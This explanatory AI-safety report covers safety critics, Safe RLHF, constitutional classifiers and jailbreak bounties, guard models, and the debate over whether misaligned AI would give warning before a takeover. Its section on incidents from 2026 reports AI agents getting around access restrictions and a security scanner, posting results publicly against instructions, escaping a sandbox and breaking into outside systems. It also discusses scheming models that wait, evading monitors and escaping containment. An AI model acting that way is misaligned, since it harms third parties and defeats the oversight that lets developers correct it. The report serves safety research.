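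Training a model against an estimate of its failure rate might only hide the dangerous behaviour from the estimate, as with other ways of looking inside a model. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* notes that most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond the program's output for each input. If a network's parameters were scrambled in this way, no inspection of the finished network would be reliable, which is one reason the Center wants to monitor training from the start.

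Every estimate also depends on the inputs the developers assume. Even a perfect estimator would give a failure rate of zero for Hubinger's system that misbehaves in 2030 if all the inputs came from earlier years.

A very low estimate does protect against some changes. If no situation becomes more than K times as common in use as the developers assumed, the failure rate can rise by at most a factor of K. A rate of 1 in a trillion would stay at or below 1 in a million even if some situations became a million times as common. But this bound fails if a situation occurs that the developers gave a probability of zero. Schwarzer and Niekum prove a related result for forecasts. If the number of queries is large enough, two sets of inputs can be almost identical by standard statistical measures and still differ by any amount in their highest risk.

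The Center would have attackers search for a dangerous distribution of inputs, which is easier than finding one dangerous input. The distribution could be broad enough to include inputs the attackers cannot construct. For example, random strings of 309 digits include the prime factors of RSA-2048. But the chance of drawing one of them is less than 1 in 10^308, so a controller that commits sabotage when it reads a factor would have an estimated failure rate of almost zero. That estimate would be correct for random digits, but it would no longer be useful if somebody published the factors.

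## Which lessons from safety critics carry over to advanced AI?

Developers can use an estimated failure rate to decide whether to use a system, but the estimate does not stop any particular failure. In robotics, safety critics are used to stop individual failures. Experiments with them suggest keeping the safety signal separate from the reward, overestimating risk where data are scarce, collecting failures where they do no harm, keeping a person able to block actions, and expecting the critic to get worse as failures disappear. Work on language models now offers some evidence about each of these five lessons. Most of it concerns accidents and *misuse*, in which a person uses an AI system to do harm. Much less concerns failures that the system itself chooses.

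### Keep the safety signal separate from the reward

Developers often train language models by *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and developers train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. That single score has to cover both helpfulness and safety. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed plan is more helpful and a refusal is safer, so each rater has to decide which matters more.

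In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) asked people to rate helpfulness and safety separately. Raters agreed on 69% of helpfulness judgements and 67% of safety judgements, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall preference. The researchers trained a reward model on the helpfulness ratings and a *cost model* on the safety ratings. The cost model scores harmful answers above 0 and harmless ones below 0.

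Ideally, the language model would earn as much reward as possible without ever giving an answer with a cost above 0. A limit on every possible answer is hard to enforce with reinforcement learning, so Dai and colleagues limited the average instead:

maximize E[R(y, x)], subject to E[C(y, x)] + d ≤ 0

Here x is a prompt, y is the model's answer, R is the reward, C is the cost, E is the average over prompts and answers, and d adjusts how strict the limit is. Training multiplies the cost by a weight, λ, and subtracts the result from the reward. The weight rises while the average cost is too high and falls once the model meets the limit. After three rounds of this training, the share of harmful answers on a set of test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Seven versions with a fixed weight all balanced high reward and low cost less well.

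The limit on average cost has a serious flaw, because very safe answers can offset harmful ones. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with two prompts. The answer to one has a cost of −10 and the answer to the other has a cost of 5. The average is −2.5, so the model meets the limit even though one of its two answers is harmful. By the same arithmetic, 999,999 answers with a cost of −1 could offset a single catastrophe with a cost of 900,000.

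Peng and colleagues also showed this in training. They started with a model that already met the limit on average harm, although nearly half its answers were unsafe. Further training with that limit did not make it safer. Their own method reduced the number of unsafe answers. It counts only harm scores above 0, so safe answers cannot offset harmful ones.

Other methods concentrate on the worst answers. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) uses *conditional value at risk*, the average result over the worst cases, which make up a chosen fraction of all cases. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) requires that, for every level of cost, the new model be no more likely to exceed it than a reference model is. The table applies each idea to the two-prompt example, with a reference model whose answers both have a cost of −1.

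| Rule | Result for costs of −10 and 5 | Does the model pass? |
|---|---|---|
| The average cost must not exceed 0 | The average is −2.5 | Yes |
| The average must not exceed 0 when negative costs count as 0 | The average is 2.5 | No |
| The average of the worst half must not exceed 0 | The average is 5 | No |
| No level of cost may be more likely than with the reference model | Half the answers cost more than 0, and none of the reference model's do | No |

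These rules still depend on a cost model that detects the harm and on prompts that elicit it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF does not even guarantee that the trained model will meet its limit on average cost, and proposes a method that guarantees this with high confidence.

A model can also learn to satisfy the cost model without becoming equally safe. In tests by Peng and colleagues, the cost model used in training rated 96% of their main model's answers safe, while GPT-4 rated 72% safe on a mostly different set of prompts. Overfitting may explain little of this gap, because the second test was already harsher on the untrained model, which scored 44% on the first test and 24% on the second. Peng and colleagues take the large improvement on both tests as evidence against overfitting.

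Separating safety from reward makes sense for every kind of failure, because it stops good performance elsewhere from making up for a catastrophe. For failures that a system chooses, developers also need at least one safety judge that plays no part in training, because a system can learn to exploit any judge it trains against.

### Overestimate the risk where data are thin

Conservative safety critics in robotics predict a high risk for untried actions. Anthropic has applied similar caution to *constitutional classifiers*, separate AI models that check what users ask Claude and what it answers. These classifiers block material that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

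*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype so cautious that it would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's website. A later version, focused more narrowly on chemical weapons, increased refusals by only 0.38 percentage points. The researchers achieved this partly by giving the classifiers many more examples of harmless requests and partly by adjusting the threshold for blocking. The classifiers could be less cautious because they had better data on the line between harmless and dangerous requests.

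Anthropic returned to wide safety margins in 2026 with a more capable model, Claude Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*, the company deliberately blocked requests it knew were probably harmless, so that only those that looked very clearly safe would get through. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's Biology Safeguards* reports that at launch, Fable 5 was blocked from answering almost all biology questions, and a less capable model answered them instead. Anthropic knew this would frustrate legitimate biologists but judged that misuse could be catastrophic. It also acknowledges that its classifiers sometimes miss dangerous content.

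This much caution is practical when there is a safe alternative. A biologist can wait or use a weaker model, but a grid controller in an emergency may not be able to do either.

Extra caution carries over to misuse, and to accidents where the system can safely stop or hand over the decision. It protects much less against failures the system causes deliberately. A critic with wide safety margins blocks actions that look unusual or suspicious, so a system planning sabotage would have a reason to use steps that look routine, because the critic has plenty of data suggesting that such steps are safe. Caution might still make sabotage harder by leaving the system fewer ways to carry it out.

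### Collect failures where they do no harm

Robotics researchers stage failures in simulators or with obstacles that a robot can hit harmlessly. Dangerous text can also be produced safely if it is kept away from people who might use it. Sharma and colleagues began with a *constitution*, a written list of permitted and forbidden subjects. A language model without the usual safety training wrote requests on these subjects, along with harmful and harmless answers. The researchers then had the examples translated, reworded and disguised in many ways, and used another model to invent new attacks. They trained classifiers on all of these examples without anyone misusing Claude.

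To test the prototype, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a *universal jailbreak*, a method that gets past a model's protections on nearly every dangerous question in a field. About 183 took an active part and spent an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours on it. None of them reported a jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten test questions in even half the detail of an unprotected model. One report had seemed to show this, but the cause was a software error that let some text through after the classifier had flagged it, which even a perfect critic would not have prevented.

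In automated tests with types of jailbreak left out of the later version's training data, the protected system refused more than 95% of attempts, while the same model without classifiers refused 14%.

These defences did not stop every attack. Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that a public challenge found one universal jailbreak. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested a system of the same design and found four attacks that got it to answer every test question in at least half the detail an unprotected model gives. These attacks took an average of 27 hours to find. The system had judged requests and answers separately, which left gaps between the two checks, so the researchers built versions that judge each answer together with its request. The table counts attacks that got answers to at least six of eight test questions.

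| System | Successful attacks | Attempts | Successes per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks of request and answer | 13 | 695,000 | 19 |
| Joint check | 2 | 226,000 | 9 |
| Joint check in two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 9 |
| Final version | 1 | 198,000 | 5 |

The final version refused only 0.05% of real traffic over a month and costs far less to run than the earlier ones. Its advantage in safety is less certain. With one successful attack in 198,000 attempts, the underlying rate could be from about 0.1 to 28 per million, a range that includes the rate for the oldest system. The results also depend on who attacks. Nobody in the paid programme found a universal jailbreak that made the two-stage version answer in as much detail as an unprotected model, but experts outside the programme, using automated tools and substantial effort, did find universal jailbreaks.

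Staged failures work well here because people can say in advance what they want to forbid, and language models can write many examples of it. The approach should also work for accidents that people can imagine and simulate. Sharma and colleagues suggest that developers could update the constitution to cover misaligned AI. For example, a language model could write thousands of fictional records of a controller sabotaging a grid. But those records, like a simulator, would contain only what somebody thought to include, so the critic would be learning from guesses about these failures rather than from experience.

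### Keep someone able to block the action

The person who supervised the Atari agents watched every frame, but nobody can watch everything that thousands of AI agents do on computers all day. Developers are therefore building *guard models*, AI systems that judge agents' actions in place of a human supervisor.

*OSGuard* (2026) describes a guard for agents that operate a computer. Before each action, the guard receives the user's instruction, the current state of the screen and the agent's proposed action. It labels the action as allowed, unrelated to the task, or unsafe. If the action is allowed, it goes ahead. Otherwise, the guard gives the reason for its label and the agent proposes another action. *EMBGuard* (2026) describes a similar guard for robots, which uses an image from the robot's camera to identify hazards.

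Other guards try to detect danger before the agent takes a harmful step. *DreamGuard* (2026) keeps a running estimate of risk as an agent works, so that several weak warning signs can add up. On one benchmark, it intervened before the first hazardous action 96.3% of the time, more often than any other guard tested.

Letting an agent try again after a guard objects is valuable against accidents, since an agent that has made a mistake will usually accept the correction. An agent that wants to do harm could use the objections to improve its next attempt. Even if it learned nothing from them, repeated attempts would help it. If a guard stops each harmful proposal with a probability of 96.3%, and its errors are independent, an agent that makes 20 proposals has about a 53% chance of getting at least one through. Developers could instead have a person step in after the first serious objection.

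Guards also have to deal with harms they were not designed for. *AgentTrust* (2026) examines which threats need a learned judge and whether such a judge generalizes to situations where fixed rules fail. The results for unfamiliar jailbreaks are encouraging, but those attacks were new ways of asking for a known kind of harm, and a guard might do much worse on a new kind.

One such gap is harm caused by doing nothing. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (2026) observes that existing guards and tests mainly check whether an agent is performing a forbidden action, and it examines obligations the agent fails to meet. Suppose a grid controller notices that a transformer is about to fail and does not tell the operators. Every action it takes is harmless, so the guard approves them all. A controller could also deliberately cause a blackout by staying silent, and the guard would have no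 action to block.

The power to stop a system still helps when an AI deliberately chooses a harmful action, because blocking the action prevents the harm whatever the motive. Judgement about when to use that power carries over less well, because it is reliable mainly for accidents and misuse that look dangerous to the person or guard model watching.

### Expect the critic to get worse as failures disappear

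Lipton and colleagues' agents forgot the cliff once their recent experience contained no falls. Developers of language models can avoid this by keeping old examples of failures, but they still run out of new ones. Over Dai and colleagues' three rounds of training, the language model learned to handle most of the original safety-related prompts. From the second round onwards, researchers had to attack the model themselves to find prompts that still caused failures.

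The cost model's accuracy at telling safe answers from harmful ones was 95.62% in the first round, 84.54% in the second and 85.88% in the third. The drop is weak evidence that the model got worse, because the later prompts came partly from people looking for weaknesses and were probably harder to judge. Its accuracy at ranking two answers by harmfulness stayed between 74% and 76%. But a critic can become less reliable in use as the cases get harder, even if it loses none of its earlier ability.

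Human supervisors can also become less reliable as an agent improves. Suppose a guard catches 95% of hazardous actions and wrongly flags 0.05% of safe ones. If one action in 1,000 is hazardous, about two-thirds of the guard's alarms are real. If the agent improves until only one action in a million is hazardous, about one alarm in 500 is real. A supervisor who has correctly dismissed the last 400 alarms may dismiss the next one without looking closely.

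The warning applies to misuse, accidents and deliberate failures by the system itself, but the remedy works only for the first two. Companies can pay people to keep attacking the system, and real attackers will supply further examples of misuse. Developers can create harder simulations to find more accidents. But if a system chooses when to fail, a long period without failures might mean that it has become safer or that it has become better at waiting. Old examples of clumsy sabotage would not help the critic tell the difference.

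### Does a critic built from the same model share its blind spots?

Each of these defences can fail, so developers combine them. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) shows why the benefit depends on whether the defences fail together. If ten defences fail independently, each 10% of the time, all ten fail once in 10 billion cases. If they always fail in the same cases, all ten fail 10% of the time, so nine of them add no protection.

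If all ten defences share a weakness that shows up in just 1% of cases, the combined failure rate is at least 1%, which is 100 million times higher than the rate calculated for independent defences. Dung and Mai compared seven methods for training or designing safe AI and tentatively concluded that many of their weaknesses are shared. They left out monitoring, but suggest it could be a promising addition because it works so differently.

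The prototype constitutional classifiers were versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the same model they protected, and they still withstood thousands of hours of attacks. Such a critic has a clear advantage because it can understand roughly whatever the protected model can. Sharma and colleagues also found that larger classifiers resisted jailbreaks better, so using a much weaker model as the critic weakens the defense.

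Cunningham and colleagues measured the overlap between critics more directly. They tested a larger and a smaller classifier that both read the conversation, and a *probe*, a simple formula that detects signs of harmful content in the protected model's activations. On about 7,000 attempted jailbreaks, the larger classifier's scores correlated more closely with the smaller classifier's scores than with the probe's. Combining the larger classifier with the probe also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers. The probe had learned from labels supplied by another Claude-based classifier, so its errors probably differed because it looked at activations instead of the conversation. This suggests that a second critic helps more if it uses a different kind of evidence.

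When the concern is accidents, a critic built from the same model as the system it checks is likely to share that system's gaps in knowledge. If a grid controller has never learned that a certain pattern of voltages is dangerous, a copy of it acting as critic will probably approve an action that produces that pattern. A critic trained on other data, or an ordinary program that checks physical limits, might catch the mistake.

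An AI that causes failures deliberately poses a problem that the jailbreak tests did not examine, because the attackers in those tests were people and the protected model was not trying to help them. If training has given an agent a harmful goal, a critic made from the same model might share it, much as Hubinger feared for an overseer built from the system it judges. Even if the critic does not share the goal, the agent could use its knowledge of itself to predict what the critic will notice. A probe may be harder to predict, but Cunningham and colleagues trained theirs to recognise dangerous content, and a sabotage plan made up of ordinary switching commands might contain nothing it would recognise.

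## Will there be chances to learn from smaller failures first?

Developers can test critics, guards and training methods only on AI systems whose failures people can survive. If systems fail in small ways before they can fail in large ones, developers can use the small failures to improve their methods. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who oppose building more powerful AI, argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that learning from small failures will not be enough, because people will get only one try at aligning a system whose failure they could not survive.

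### The argument that there is only one try

Yudkowsky and Soares write about *superintelligence*, AI that is vastly better than people at almost every intellectual task. In *Resources for Chapter 10*, a page on the book's website, they define the problem as getting useful work from a superintelligence "reliably and without causing a catastrophe". They divide the future into two periods, Before and After. In the Before period, AI cannot kill everyone or stop people from changing its goals. In the After period, it must never try to kill everyone, because it would succeed.

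Researchers have to align AI before it has a realistic chance of taking over, and rely on the result after that. However many systems they test beforehand, none of them has such a chance, so a good record doesn't show what any of them would do if it had the chance.

A commenter on *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* quotes a passage from the book's online material making the same point with a co-worker called Bob. People could try Bob out as mock dictator of a town before making him dictator of a country. But the townspeople could watch him and throw him out, so the trial would reveal little about what he would do with an army.

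Researchers could try to convince an AI in the laboratory that it has a real chance to take over, or read its internal state to predict what it would do. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that this might work with a good enough theory of how the AI thinks. But nobody could fully test the theory in advance, and an AI's thinking may change a great deal as it becomes superintelligent.

Yudkowsky wrote in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that failing on the first really dangerous try is fatal. In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), he complains that people keep taking this to mean that researchers can learn nothing from experiments with weaker AI. He thinks they can learn something, but it may not be enough.

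Some of his examples come from spaceflight. NASA built the Mars Observer probe with experience from earlier missions, tests in conditions meant to resemble space, and exact knowledge of the relevant physics, but lost it three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The most likely explanation is that propellant vapours leaked into the fuel lines over 11 months of flight, which the tests on Earth had not reproduced, and exploded when the engine restarted.

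Engineers could correct mistakes on an earlier probe, Viking 1, by sending it new software. In 1982, an update meant to protect its battery overwrote the program that pointed its antenna, and NASA never regained contact. The mistake cut the link engineers needed to correct it. An AI system would similarly prevent its developers from correcting it if it disabled its own retraining.

Yudkowsky also argues that gradual change does not guarantee time to learn. In 1940 the German army crossed the Ardennes forest one battalion after another, but France could not rebuild its defences before the next battalion arrived. Although France fought many small battles against German soldiers, it had only one chance at the war.

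### From safe inputs to dangerous ones

In a September 2025 talk, Joe Carlsmith, who writes about AI risk, described the same difficulty as a problem of generalization. He calls a situation a *dangerous input* if it gives an AI an option with a non-trivial chance of permanently disempowering humanity, and a *safe input* if it doesn't. Developers can train and test an AI on safe inputs as much as they like, but its good behaviour has to carry over to dangerous inputs on the first try.

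It also has to carry over every time after that. If each new model had a 1% chance of seizing power when it could, the chance that at least one of 50 models did so would be about 40%.

Carlsmith thinks a first try can succeed. He is confident that his friend Bob wouldn't shoot him if he handed Bob a gun, even though Bob has never had the chance. The first human moon landing succeeded after many tests of other kinds. But Bob's motives are familiar, and the moon landing's engineers faced no adversary. Carlsmith's greatest worry is that a power-seeking AI might undermine the tests while it is still too weak to take power.

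Some safe inputs are also out of reach because developers cannot construct them, as with the factors of RSA-2048.

A safe input can involve a weaker AI, or an equally capable one with fewer options. Carlsmith prefers to make an AI more capable while its options are still limited, study it thoroughly, and only then give it more options. For example, the operators of a power grid could spend a year testing a much improved controller on a simulated grid before connecting it to the real one. If they connected it immediately, they would face a new system and a new danger at the same time.

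He divides the technical problem into four steps:

1. Get the AI to follow instructions on the safe inputs that people can test.
2. Make sure it isn't faking this behaviour.
3. Learn enough about how AI systems generalize to be justifiably confident that it will also follow instructions on dangerous inputs.
4. Give it instructions that rule out taking over.

Small failures help most with the first step, where developers can see what went wrong and try again. If the second step fails, a clean record on the first is little reassurance, because the AI may have behaved well to win the developers' trust.

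### The case for learning by degrees

*A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, by an alignment researcher, criticizes the book for dwelling on reactor and spacecraft accidents while leaving out all the reactors that worked and the spacecraft that returned safely. It also argues that AI will advance through many generations rather than cross a single threshold, with each generation somewhat more capable than the last and trusted with somewhat more. On this view, developers have to predict the next generation from all the earlier ones, which is much easier than predicting a superintelligence from a chatbot.

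On this view, misaligned systems will cause visible failures that grow over time. For none to appear, every generation of systems would have to hide its intentions perfectly while making mistakes at everything else. A model that hid them in 99.99% of a million conversations would still reveal them about 100 times. The reviewer concedes that people might explain the failures away and end in disaster anyway, but they would have had many shots and "missed them all".

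Others in the discussion of the review reply that fixing visible failures leaves the main question open. Suppose developers catch a model scheming, improve their monitoring, and never catch it again. Training may have removed the scheming, or the model may have decided, in a brief thought the monitor missed, that it could not win yet. Developers would find out whether the monitor was good enough only when the model could take over, and if the monitor failed then, nobody could improve it.

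Another participant points out that a machine built in America usually works in Australia. New conditions matter only if they differ in a way that affects the machine. Having the power to take over may make little difference to how often a system misreads a sensor, but a system waiting for a chance to take over would respond to exactly that power. The one-try argument is therefore much stronger for deliberate failures than for accidental ones.

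Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) fault the book for its lack of evidence. The most direct evidence would be missing even if the argument were correct, since nobody can observe a superintelligence with a real chance to take over before one exists. But for the same reason, years of good behaviour count for less against the argument than against an ordinary prediction, so it needs other support, such as signs that training produces systems that wait for such a chance.

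In a 2022 debate with Gabriel Alfour, published by Alfour's organisation, Conjecture, Christiano described how researchers might look for such signs. They could build a small setting where an overseer corrects an AI whenever it cheats, but where a clever enough AI can disable the overseer. If more capable versions went straight from behaving well to disabling the overseer, with no failed attempts in between, people would have seen the dangerous pattern without being harmed by it.

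Christiano also recommended methods that have no particular reason to break just as failures become catastrophic. For example, a plan that relies on understanding a network's internals can fail visibly today if nobody understands the internals of current networks. He estimated a more than 50% chance that researchers could study deception in advance if it becomes a problem.

Alfour doubted that laboratory results would persuade people, and expected AI systems not to misbehave in the real world until they thought they had enough power to succeed. He also thought that methods that worked in the laboratory would stop working outside it. For instance, a model that could keep notes on the internet might store information where tools for inspecting its neural network would not find it.

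Christiano acknowledged that warnings might not appear. A system might be deceptive even if no similar case had turned up in the laboratory. Training with human judges might also teach a system to behave well under human-level supervision, in which case it would fail only once it could outwit people.

Time to study nearly human-level systems would help, though we can only guess how much. A commenter on *The problem* estimated that three years of work on such systems, before they became clearly superintelligent, would make an AI takeover about three times less likely.

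### When would a misaligned system give itself away?

Part of this dispute depends on how long a misaligned system would wait. Suppose developers will shut it down if it tries to seize control and fails. Let p be its chance of succeeding now, and q the chance that its goal will eventually be achieved if it waits. A system that cares only about that goal should act as soon as p exceeds q.

If the AI expects its developers to replace it soon with a model that has different goals, q might be 5%. As its abilities grow, it will act when p passes 5%, and people will have about a 95% chance of surviving the attempt and learning from it. But if it expects future models to share its goal, q might be 80%. Then it will wait until p passes 80%, and the first attempt that anyone sees will probably succeed.

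In the discussion of the review, one commenter allows that an AI might try to take over with only a 10% chance of success because it expects stronger AI systems to follow. Another asks what would happen if all scheming systems were allies, so that each was content to let a later one take over. The reviewer thinks this is unlikely, because a model would have to care only about taking over and also identify with models that do not exist yet.

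Real systems may not calculate this precisely. Models as inconsistent as those Hägele and colleagues tested might act too early, which would give people more warnings, but mainly about systems with poor judgement.

### What the incidents of 2026 taught

OpenAI defends *iterative deployment*, in which developers give a few people access to a system, correct the problems that appear, and then widen access. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model spent an hour finding a way around restrictions on outside access, whereas earlier models had given up. It then posted its results on a public website, despite instructions to share them only on the company's Slack.

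In another case, a security scanner blocked the model when it tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. The model found a way past the scanner and said so in its comments to the user and in its written reasoning.

OpenAI paused access, turned the incidents into new tests, and built a monitor that evaluates a whole session instead of one action at a time. It also found that its models were worse at retaining instructions during long tasks, and that training them to retain instructions kept them aligned for longer. When it replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more misbehaviour and missed only minor cases. OpenAI then restored limited access and reported no serious evasion of safeguards over the following weeks.

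This is how gradual learning is supposed to work, although a few weeks of limited use is a short trial. The incidents also showed that OpenAI's existing pre-deployment tests missed ways in which a more persistent model failed. The company learned of these failures only because people were using the model.

OpenAI published that account in July 2026. That month, its agents escaped from a *sandbox*, a closed-off computing environment, during a cybersecurity evaluation. They then broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports. The lessons from internal use had not prevented a much more serious failure in an evaluation. OpenAI said in August that it had focused its monitoring on internal use and on training runs for its most advanced models, which it considered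 the riskiest.

After the break-in, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. The company was also responding to early evidence that its upcoming model, Astra, might be able to cause severe harm through cyberattacks. It extended its monitoring to all evaluations and reinforcement-learning runs of its most advanced models.

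OpenAI then replayed the recorded activity from July under the new safeguards. The safeguards raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before the agents broke into Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. This is encouraging, but OpenAI already knew what had happened when it built the safeguards.

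An incident in September gives better evidence. A model in training used a configuration error to reach the internet. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI had become much faster at detecting an escape but had not prevented this one. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models, cut off their access to the internet, and had teams of AI agents try to break out. It resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

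Redwood Research and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found further gaps as outside reviewers. They reported in October that agents could have used one weakness to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its safeguards in actual use, but the reviewers had not verified this. By then the company had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents, so it had many smaller failures to learn from.

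OpenAI also held back a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives this decision as an example of what the company does when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. A developer that delays a model for this reason can act before the model's failures harm the public.

The incidents therefore support the reviewer's prediction that serious, visible failures would come well before any takeover and that developers would change their methods in response. They also support Yudkowsky's warning that precautions that look sufficient can fail under new conditions. Neither prediction is much evidence about whether any of these systems was holding back worse behavior until later.

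The table shows what small incidents can teach about three possible causes of misbehaviour.

| Cause | Do small incidents reveal it? | Does correcting them help? |
|---|---|---|
| The system loses track of an instruction | Yes | Yes |
| It breaks rules in order to finish its task | Yes, if it does so openly | Yes, unless it learns to hide what it does |
| It is waiting for a chance to take control | Only if it misjudges its chances | Perhaps, if the correction also changes its goal |

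Forgotten instructions explain part of what OpenAI saw, and better memory can fix that part. The model that got past the scanner belongs in the second row. It described what it was doing, so developers could find the behaviour and train against it. If it broke the rule because it gives too little weight to restrictions in general, training might also make it less likely to seize a larger opportunity. But if it learned only that its developers dislike it evading scanners, it could still seize that opportunity.

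Developers cannot tell from a fall in the number of incidents which of these the model has learned. They would need other evidence, such as tests of new kinds of restriction or signs inside the network.

People also learn from incidents how developers respond to warnings. In his debate with Alfour, Christiano guessed that concern about significant but subtle risks would delay AI development by three to six months, and that the delay would be one to two years in a typical scenario that ends badly. The pause in August lasted two weeks, and the one in September was over by 1 October. These were one company's decisions, not the industry's, and a more frightening incident might lead to a longer pause.

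### Arguing for safety before the trial

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement-learning run for the most advanced models. Ideally, each document would be a *safety case*, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety cases come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Buhl and colleagues' plan for keeping the stakes low was a sketch of a safety case for AI.

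Developers usually seek approval before they release a product. In the 2026 incidents, however, OpenAI's agents reached outside systems during evaluation and training, which is a reason to ask for the argument earlier. OpenAI's first guidelines cover technical safeguards, working practices and the investigation of incidents.

A simple safety case for a training run might rest on four claims: the model cannot reach the internet, a monitor will detect it if it does, people will stop it within an hour, and it cannot do irreparable harm in that hour. The September incident would be evidence against the first claim and for the second. The weakness that METR and Redwood found would be evidence against the second. If the claims are written down, critics can identify the one the case depends on most and challenge it before the run continues.

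As models improve, developers need different arguments to show that they are safe. When the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) began planning work on safety cases, it noted that existing models were too weak to cause certain severe harms, such as an irreversible loss of human control. For those harms, developers could rely on tests of a model's capabilities. Once a model is capable of the harm, they have to argue that their safeguards will prevent it or that the model will not try to cause it.

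The second argument is especially hard to make. *Toward safety cases for AI scheming*, a 2024 proposal by Apollo Research and others, sketches how a developer might argue that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe through scheming, but acknowledges that the sketch lacks details crucial to a strong case. Much of the evidence would come from safe inputs, so the developer would still need a reason to believe that the system would also behave well on dangerous ones.

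OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aircraft or reactors, because unexpected complexity emerges at each new level of capability. This comes close to Yudkowsky's objection, because if each level brings surprises, an argument based on one level may fail at the next.

Safety cases could still improve developers' decisions. Joshua Clymer, a researcher quoted in *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, expects most of their value to come from making researchers think more clearly. Working on safety cases drew his attention to problems that are too rare to appear in tests but common enough to occur in use. The same article warns that asking people to argue that a system is safe may encourage them to defend a conclusion they already want instead of assessing the risk.

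By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before employees could use a research model, and again before its public release. This resembles Carlsmith's advice to study a capable system before widening its options. The company's own advisory group may review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. Reviewers with no stake in the training run would be better able to resist pressure to find the model safe.

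OpenAI also tests its containment by having teams of its strongest models try to escape. This may uncover weaknesses that people would miss, but it cannot show that a stronger model would fail to escape. And if one of the testing models had a goal of its own, it could omit the best escape route from its report.
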